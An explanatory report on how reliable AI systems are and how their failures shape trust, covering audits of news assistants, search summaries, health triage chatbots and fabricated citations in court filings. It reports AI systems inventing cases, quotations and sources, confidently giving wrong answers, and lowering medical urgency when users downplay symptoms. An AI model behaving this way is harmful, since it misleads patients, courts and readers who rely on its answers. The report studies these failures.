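# The reliability record of AI systems and how past failures shape trust in them

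## What reliability and trust mean, and how each is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, answer questions, recognise images and drive cars, and all of them sometimes make mistakes. Most of the systems that people talk or write to run on language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to generate replies. A language model can solve a hard mathematics problem and, minutes later, cite a court case that does not exist. Invented content that a model presents as fact is called a fabrication or, more popularly, a hallucination.

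Engineers use "reliability" to describe how often a system fails, and psychologists use "trust" to describe how much people believe in it. Psychologists were studying trust among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before chatbots existed. Few users can measure a system's error rate, so they judge it by the failures they have experienced or read about, which may be a poor guide to how it will do on the next task.

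### Reliability is a rate for a stated task

Reliability is how often a system does a stated kind of task correctly under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply to AI the rules engineers use for other machines. They accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions.

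Two graders could report substantially different failure rates for the same answers if they define failure differently. If someone asks an assistant for a drug dose and it replies that it does not know, a strict grader might mark the reply as a failure, but Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for an answer. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, although most tests would score it as a success.

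A reliability figure applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, including who used the system and which version they used. Doctors and patients describe the same symptoms in different words, so the error rate on doctors' questions is a poor guide to the error rate on patients' questions. Suppliers also change the model, its standing instructions and the documents it searches, and Pan and colleagues warn that test results for an old configuration may no longer hold for the new one. The claim that "chatbots are 90 per cent reliable" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the version, the users and the task, as in "this version answered 90 per cent of 500 accountants' tax questions correctly in March".

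Testing only the model may not be enough either, because a system can fail even when each part, viewed alone, seems to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it.

### Why a count of failures is not a rate

Failures become public one at a time, through news stories, lawsuits and complaints, so they are easy to count. The base rate is the share of all uses that fail, so calculating it also requires the total number of uses. In an invented example, 1,000 failures of an assistant have come to light. These known failures make up 1 per cent of uses if people have used it 100,000 times, but 0.001 per cent, or one use in 100,000, if people have used it 100 million times.

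Even those figures assume that every failure comes to light, and many do not. The fuller calculation is:

failure rate = known failures ÷ (share of failures that come to light × number of uses)

If only one failure in twenty becomes known, the 1,000 known cases represent 20,000 actual failures, and the failure rates become 20 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Someone who knows only the count cannot tell whether the product is one that nobody should use for the task or one that fails less often than most people do.

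California required companies testing self-driving cars to report miles driven as well as failures, so their failure rates can be compared. Pan and colleagues analysed the reports from December 2017 to November 2019, counting each disengagement, when a car left autonomous mode, as a failure. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much farther that its rate was about a seventh of Zoox's, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593.

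Trends in the same data can easily mislead. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but its failures varied more from month to month than independent chance events would, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish the decline from zero. A disengagement is also not the same as a crash. Some disengagements were harmless, and the count would miss a dangerous manoeuvre if nobody took the wheel.

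### Where figures on reliability come from

Collections of cases, such as the public database of court filings that contain AI-invented citations, show that a kind of failure happens and often how. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to sort failures by cause, but decline to calculate rates from them because the reports don't record how often the systems were used. Growth in such a collection is hard to interpret for the same reason. The systems may be getting worse, more people may be using them, or judges may have started to check citations.

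An audit of sampled answers avoids this difficulty. The auditors put a chosen set of questions to the system and have knowledgeable people grade every reply, as a group of public broadcasters did with questions about the news. Because they grade the good answers along with the bad, they know the denominator. If (to invent figures again) they find 30 bad answers among 300, the failure rate is 10 per cent, and sampling error alone puts the plausible range at roughly 7 to 14 per cent. The result applies to questions like the ones they picked, and it depends on what they counted as a serious error.

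Audits are poor at detecting rare failures. A system that gives 300 good answers in a row could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent, which for a popular chatbot would mean a very large number of bad answers every day. When a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, collected cases may be the only evidence of it.

Most published accuracy figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Anyone can run a new model on the same tasks, so benchmarks are good for comparing systems. But a single score from one run leaves out a lot. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made some of the tools fail.

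One measure of consistency averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task. An agent scores 1 on a task it always or never solves, and 0 on a task it solves half the time. If one agent always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the others, while another solves every task in 60 per cent of runs, both have an accuracy of 60 per cent, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second agent's past success on a task is not much of a guide to whether it will succeed again.

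Consistency was modest in all the models, including the newest, and some still did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They define reliability as consistency, robustness and predictability, and exclude accuracy. Measured by success rate, the models had become much more reliable. The conclusion also rests on two benchmarks, which is limited evidence for a claim about AI agents in general.

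Benchmarks themselves contain mistakes. In one of the two, a simulation of airline customer service, other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the remaining 26. The agents appeared more accurate and less overconfident on the corrected set than on the full one. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong, which makes it look both less accurate and more overconfident than it is.

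A trial with real users measures what a person and a system achieve together. People leave out details, misread replies, accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so the outcome can differ widely from the model's score on the same problems. Trials come closest to ordinary use, but they are slow, and the supplier may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear. Records from everyday operation could make up for this if they paired each failure with a measure of use, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues write that no repository of such records exists yet for AI agents.

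### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Much of the vocabulary for describing how people trust and rely on machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It says designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that people use automation where it performs well and do without it where it does not.

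Trust requires something to be at stake. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from confidence on this basis, since someone with little to lose may feel confident in a system's abilities but still not trust it with a critical decision.

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An employee may also distrust a tool but use it because the employer requires it. Usage figures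 are therefore weak evidence of trust.

Researchers commonly measure trust in three ways, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used all three on the same people. Its 240 participants worked through ten problems in each of three areas (grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures) with what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Because the answers were scripted, the experiment is evidence about people's beliefs and choices, not about the accuracy of any real product.

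Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust the system" from 1 to 5. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next problem right, and chose on each problem whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Freel and colleagues also used a five-point scale, with 364 participants. Such ratings are quick to collect, but nobody can say what accuracy a 4 out of 5 corresponds to. The estimate has the same unit as accuracy, so a researcher can compare the two and see which participants misjudged the AI's accuracy and by how much.

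Participants' choice to hand a problem to the AI shows actual reliance, but it reflects more than their opinion of the AI. They handed over more problems when they thought the AI was accurate and fewer when they were confident in themselves. In the statistical model that included both factors, a ten-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of handing over a problem by about a fifth, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Someone may therefore refuse help from an AI they think is accurate because they have more confidence in themselves.

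Other experiments measure reliance by degree. A participant makes an estimate, sees the system's advice and answers again, and the researcher calculates how far the answer moved toward the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way. None of these measures alone shows whether the reliance was wise, so the researcher also has to count how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

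### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration of trust is how closely a person's belief about a system's reliability on a task matches its actual reliability. When both are expressed as percentages, the gap is believed accuracy minus actual accuracy. A positive gap is overtrust and a negative one is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. They report that its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their potential benefits. In both cases, Lee and See infer trust from what people did. They don't report how reliable the crew or the mill workers thought the automation was, and inattention or worry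 about one's job could produce the same behaviour. Experiments that ask people to estimate reliability as a number avoid that problem, but the stakes are much lower.

A person's trust can also be well calibrated on average but wrong on nearly every task. Suppose a participant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues put the assistant's accuracy at 60 per cent on every task. The average gap would be zero, yet this person would overrate the assistant by 30 points on grammar and underrate it by 30 on pictures. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust follows the particular function in use. They also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in a system's capability over time. Trust in language models needs a high degree of both, since people use one text box for dozens of different tasks and the model behind it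 changes every few months.

Calibration has a second meaning in this literature. Rabanser and colleagues apply the term to an AI system's own confidence, so a calibrated agent that reports 80 per cent confidence succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Recent models are better calibrated in this sense, which could help users judge single answers but does not make users calibrated in the first sense.

### How past failures enter into trust

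People differ in how much they trust a system even before they use it. The usual way to classify the influences on trust is a three-layer model that Hoff and Bashir published in 2015 after reviewing 127 studies of trust in automation. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time, and learned trust comes from past experience or the current interaction.

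Disposition can matter a good deal. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy at the start of a task were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, a driver's situational trust in the car may vary with the weather, the light, a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and the driver's self-confidence.

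Past failures affect trust in AI systems through learned trust. Hoff and Bashir divide this into initial learned trust, which a person has before using a system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. When a lawyer catches an assistant inventing a case, the lawyer's dynamic learned trust changes. If a colleague hears the story and then tries a different company's assistant, the story is part of the colleague's initial learned trust and can affect how they read the first answer, regardless of the new system's actual error rate.

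## Failures in answers to the public: news, search and health

Outside specialist work, people often encounter AI errors in answers about the news, summaries above search results and advice about symptoms. Since early 2025, journalists, doctors and computer scientists have tested all three. The error rates they found ranged from about 5 per cent to more than 60 per cent, and much of that variation comes from which questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

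### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The BBC led the work, in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They drew the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not select them for difficulty. After removing refusals and failed attempts, they had 2,709 graded answers. Some broadcasters added questions on local stories, which brought the total above 3,000, but the main percentages cover only the shared questions.

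The graders were 271 journalists from the same broadcasters, who did not know which assistant had written each answer. They judged each answer's accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations, and whether the cited sources supported its claims. They also judged whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant missing from the source, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant errors that could materially mislead the reader, and "some" meant minor errors that would not. Project teams then checked the evidence for every significant issue, which was more likely to remove false alarms than to add errors the first grader had missed.

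They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, and an issue of some size in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent. Gemini had a significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 per cent for ChatGPT and 30 per cent for Perplexity. Most of that gap came from sourcing, where Gemini's rate was 72 per cent and no other assistant's was above 24 per cent. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of their answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been about 34 per cent.

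The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45 per cent. This overstates the finding, because an answer with every fact right but no link to a source could count towards that figure. The 20 per cent figure for accuracy problems is closer to what most readers would understand by misrepresentation, although some sourcing failures, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it never made, are also misrepresentation.

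Gemini did this often. Graders found a wrong or unverifiable statement about sources in 54 per cent of its answers, and in no more than 4 per cent of any other assistant's. Most questions began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini tended to respond by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suggest that this request might be the cause, so people who ask a question without one might see fewer false credits. But many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from collecting their articles and lifted those blocks for the test, so in everyday use the assistants may have fewer good sources to draw on.

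Out-of-date information was among the most common errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, weeks after he had died, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Copilot also answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity gave two quotations about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotations.

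Error rates also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they rarely declined even the hard ones.

The broadcasters tested the free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model. Newer models have since replaced these, and the EBU does not appear to have repeated the audit. It was still citing the 45 per cent figure in its campaign for AI rules in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

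Public broadcasters have an interest in the result. They compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their articles, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Graders could not favour one AI company over another because the assistants' names were hidden, but they all knew that a machine had written the answers, and some were judging how an answer had treated their own employer. The broadcasters also mixed in no news summaries written by people, so nobody knows what share of those would have had a "significant issue" by the same criteria. The conflict of interest casts little doubt on the individual errors, such as those about who was pope in May 2025, because anyone can check the facts. It casts more doubt on the percentages, which depend on hundreds of judgements about what could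 mislead a reader.

### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51 per cent of 362 answers. According to DW, the German broadcaster, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content in that round introduced factual errors. In the BBC's part of the 2025 audit, 37 per cent of 237 answers had significant issues. If the answers are treated as independent, the true fall is probably between about 6 and 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

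But the rounds differed in other ways. The BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the earlier round, and free versions in the later one. If free versions are weaker, the comparison understates the improvement. However, the organisers of the larger audit had to set their questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking stories, which assistants handle badly, and this would make the comparison overstate the improvement. The EBU and BBC also mention small differences in method and definitions, and offer the comparison only as a guide to the general direction.

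The evidence that the assistants became better at presenting the news is stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate. The share of answers that blurred opinion and fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent, and the share with too little context fell from 22 to 13 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, a drop that sampling error could explain, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all.

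### Search answers and their citations

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill, identifying an article from an excerpt. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37 per cent of its queries and Grok 3, then in beta, on 94 per cent.

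ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok found more of the articles than the free versions did, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Whether the paid versions are better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

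Few people use a chatbot for this, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary searches. The main tests of 2026 used different tasks, so they don't show whether current tools do better at this one. Several cover Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results.

At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, the overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91 per cent after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people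 search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the benchmark consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, which raises error rates. Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI model, which could err in either direction. On balance, the error rate for everyday factual searches is probably below 9 per cent.

The Star also reports Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview, a 9 per cent error rate would mean about 51 million wrong overviews an hour. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found an overview on 13.7 per cent of them. At that rate the total would be about 7 million an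 hour, and lower if ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA questions. Trending searches are not typical of all searches, so both totals are only rough guides.

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. In October, Oumi found that 37 per cent of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. In February, the figure was 56 per cent.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the cited pages. The model found no support for 7.0 per cent of claims, a contradiction for 2.7 per cent, and disagreement among the cited pages for 1.4 per cent, so 11.0 per cent were unsupported in total after rounding. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the model's verdicts in a sample of 100. A typical overview makes about 13 claims, so there were on average 1.4 unsupported claims per overview, and roughly one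 contradicted claim for every three overviews. One overview referred to the Artemis II crew orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.

Whether a page supports a claim does not settle whether the claim is true, because the page may be wrong or may leave out a correct fact. The sample also leaned towards sport, which made up half the searches, and contained only 74 overviews about health.

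Health overviews did much worse in a later audit. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 questions to Google in mid-September 2026. The questions all came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Google showed an overview for 96.4 per cent of them. After correcting for their automated checker's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported 57 per cent of the statements they were cited for, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 per cent. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

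The questions explain part of the difference from the 11 per cent that Xu and colleagues found. Half of the HealthBench questions were longer than 30 words, while most trending searches had three words or fewer. The checkers explain another part, since the one Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than people. But even their human coders found no support for a third of the statements in a sample of 100.

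More surprisingly, well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. The correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, and overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The audit cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, a row of links was almost useless to readers as a sign of accuracy for these questions.

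### What physicians found missing

Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against rubrics that physicians had written for each HealthBench question, listing what a good answer should contain and avoid. In a check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another. The overviews earned 38 per cent of the available points overall, with 54 per cent for accuracy and 22 per cent for completeness.

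Missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, partly because overviews averaged 283 words and the rubrics were written for somewhat longer chatbot replies. Outright errors were less common, though the rate depended on the test. On a general check for factual errors, 93 per cent of overviews passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named in advance a specific claim that would be wrong or harmful, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 22 per cent of overviews made at least one such claim, including 28 per cent of those that had passed the general check.

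Agnoli and colleagues suggest hiding or ignoring AI Overviews until they improve. Their evidence is incomplete because they did not grade the ordinary search results against the same rubrics. They found that the ordinary results came from slightly more credible sites, but a person who opens two of those pages may also miss most of what a physician would want them to know.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. It compared AI Overviews with the featured snippets that sometimes appear on the same results page, which are boxes containing an extract from a single website. The two were inconsistent with each other in 33 per cent of cases. This measure does not depend on a grader's view of the right medical answer, but it cannot show which of the two was wrong.

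### The same models, alone and with lay users

In all these audits the graders read the answers themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from the University of Oxford published in February 2026, tested what happens when members of the public have to get the answer out of the model and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

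Participants played the patient. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
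| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The model could name a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but access to it gave people no measurable benefit.

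The table shows that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. The models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations with users, down from 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 users had left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those added more later. Users also seem to have left the relevant condition out of their final answer in at least half of the conversations where one came up. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

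The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Doctors are trained to draw out what patients leave unsaid. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own words and a well-described case. It cites a classic study in which the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients. In the Oxford trial, participants had to do much of the history-taking themselves.

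Tests without human participants poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on matching topics, and the scores were largely unrelated to people's results with the same models. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model. The simulated patients got better results than real people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

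The trial's participants were acting, and a person with a real headache knows more about it and has more to lose. The models were also old by the time the trial appeared. Newer ones may ask better questions, which could narrow the gap considerably, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them. The contrast between 95 and 34 per cent is good evidence that a model's score alone can be a badly misleading guide to how well it works for the public, but it doesn't show how well today's chatbots perform.

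### Consumer health chatbots and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of how it handled triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, clinicians wrote 60 cases, the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, and three physicians independently set the right level of urgency.

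ChatGPT Health rated 52 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65 per cent of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the chatbot recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for two life-threatening conditions, diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure. The chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well.

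Other tests give very different figures for emergencies. In the September 2026 audit by Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency for 95 per cent of 413 questions about emergency referral. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies in one version of the test but assigned only 45.5 per cent of the 112 cases to the right triage level. Because there were only 28 emergencies, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12 per cent.

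The cases explain some of the disagreement, since a stroke is easier to recognise than early respiratory failure, but the test format matters too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication of the ChatGPT Health study with five leading models, comparing the study's tightly constrained prompts with messages written the way patients write. The paper criticises the original prompts for cutting off the assistant's access to web sources and other outside information, which is part of what makes it useful. It concludes that the test format changes how models behave and that researchers need to measure this effect, but it does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. The 52 per cent figure is therefore best read as a failure rate for difficult written cases under restrictive instructions. The rate among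 ordinary users could be lower, or it could be higher if they describe their symptoms as incompletely as the Oxford participants did.

Even correct advice may be hard to follow. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, includes a reply to the message "I feel dizzy" that contains relevant medical content but does not make it easy to tell what to do now. A physician grading that reply might find the right recommendation that a worried patient would miss.

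People also play their symptoms down. In some versions of the cases in the ChatGPT Health study, family or friends did this. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would shift were then 11.7 times as high (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6), and most shifts were towards less urgent care. *SIM-UT* (October 2026) found a similar weakness in triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model, using more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children, but they tended to lower the urgency when the simulated user said that the bleeding had almost stopped, that nothing hurt or that the hospital was hard to reach. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial, so the *SIM-UT* result is better evidence that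 the weakness exists than of how often it affects patients.

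## Failures in professional work: law, science, software and delegated projects

Professionals who use AI pass its output on to people such as judges, journal readers and clients, who may not know that a machine produced it. Failures are best documented in law, because lawyers have to cite their sources, their opponents have a reason to check those citations, and judges often publish what they find.

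### From Mata v. Avianca to a database of cases

The first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began with a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers had only a limited subscription to legal databases, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, their brief cited at least six cases that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, partly for the original error and partly for defending it.

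The judge attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then loaded the fake case's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. He lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, though he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, and others involve false quotations or misdescribed real cases. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the total had reached 2,334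 by 23 November 2026.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59 per cent) and lawyers for 587 (39 per cent). Most of the rest involved people such as expert witnesses and judges. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

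Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases decided up to October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. But small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers file fake citations more often than others do. The database is also a poor guide to which AI tools are worst, because it did not identify the tool in 466 of the 587 lawyers' entries that Vaquill counted.

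### Why the count cannot show an error rate

In late December 2025 the database held 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database more than tripled in the next eleven months, but the base rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI.

That number was almost certainly growing. In a 2026 Law360 Pulse survey, 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports the survey and describes free software that can compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million. Courts have more reason to check citations and can do so more easily, so they probably catch a larger share of fake ones than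 they did in 2023.

Charlotin's methods also changed the count. Publicity brought him referrals, and he now uses targeted searches and automated extraction to find decisions. Others looking at the same courts get different totals. UNC Law Library found that in early June 2026 he listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for fake citations and Westlaw had flagged 797.

The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but neither the fall nor the earlier rise is enough to settle the matter. Recent decisions can take time to reach the database, judges may have stopped writing about a fault that no longer surprises them,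 and people may be checking their filings more carefully.

Less obvious errors may be replacing obvious ones. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Courts probably miss more of these errors, because someone has to read the case to find them, whereas software can quickly establish that a case does not exist.

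### How often legal research tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of legal research tools, used more than 200 queries written for the study to test GPT-4 and three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. All three products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

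Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from the legal research products they tested. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) lists rates of 17 per cent for Lexis+ AI, 33 per cent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43 per cent for GPT-4.

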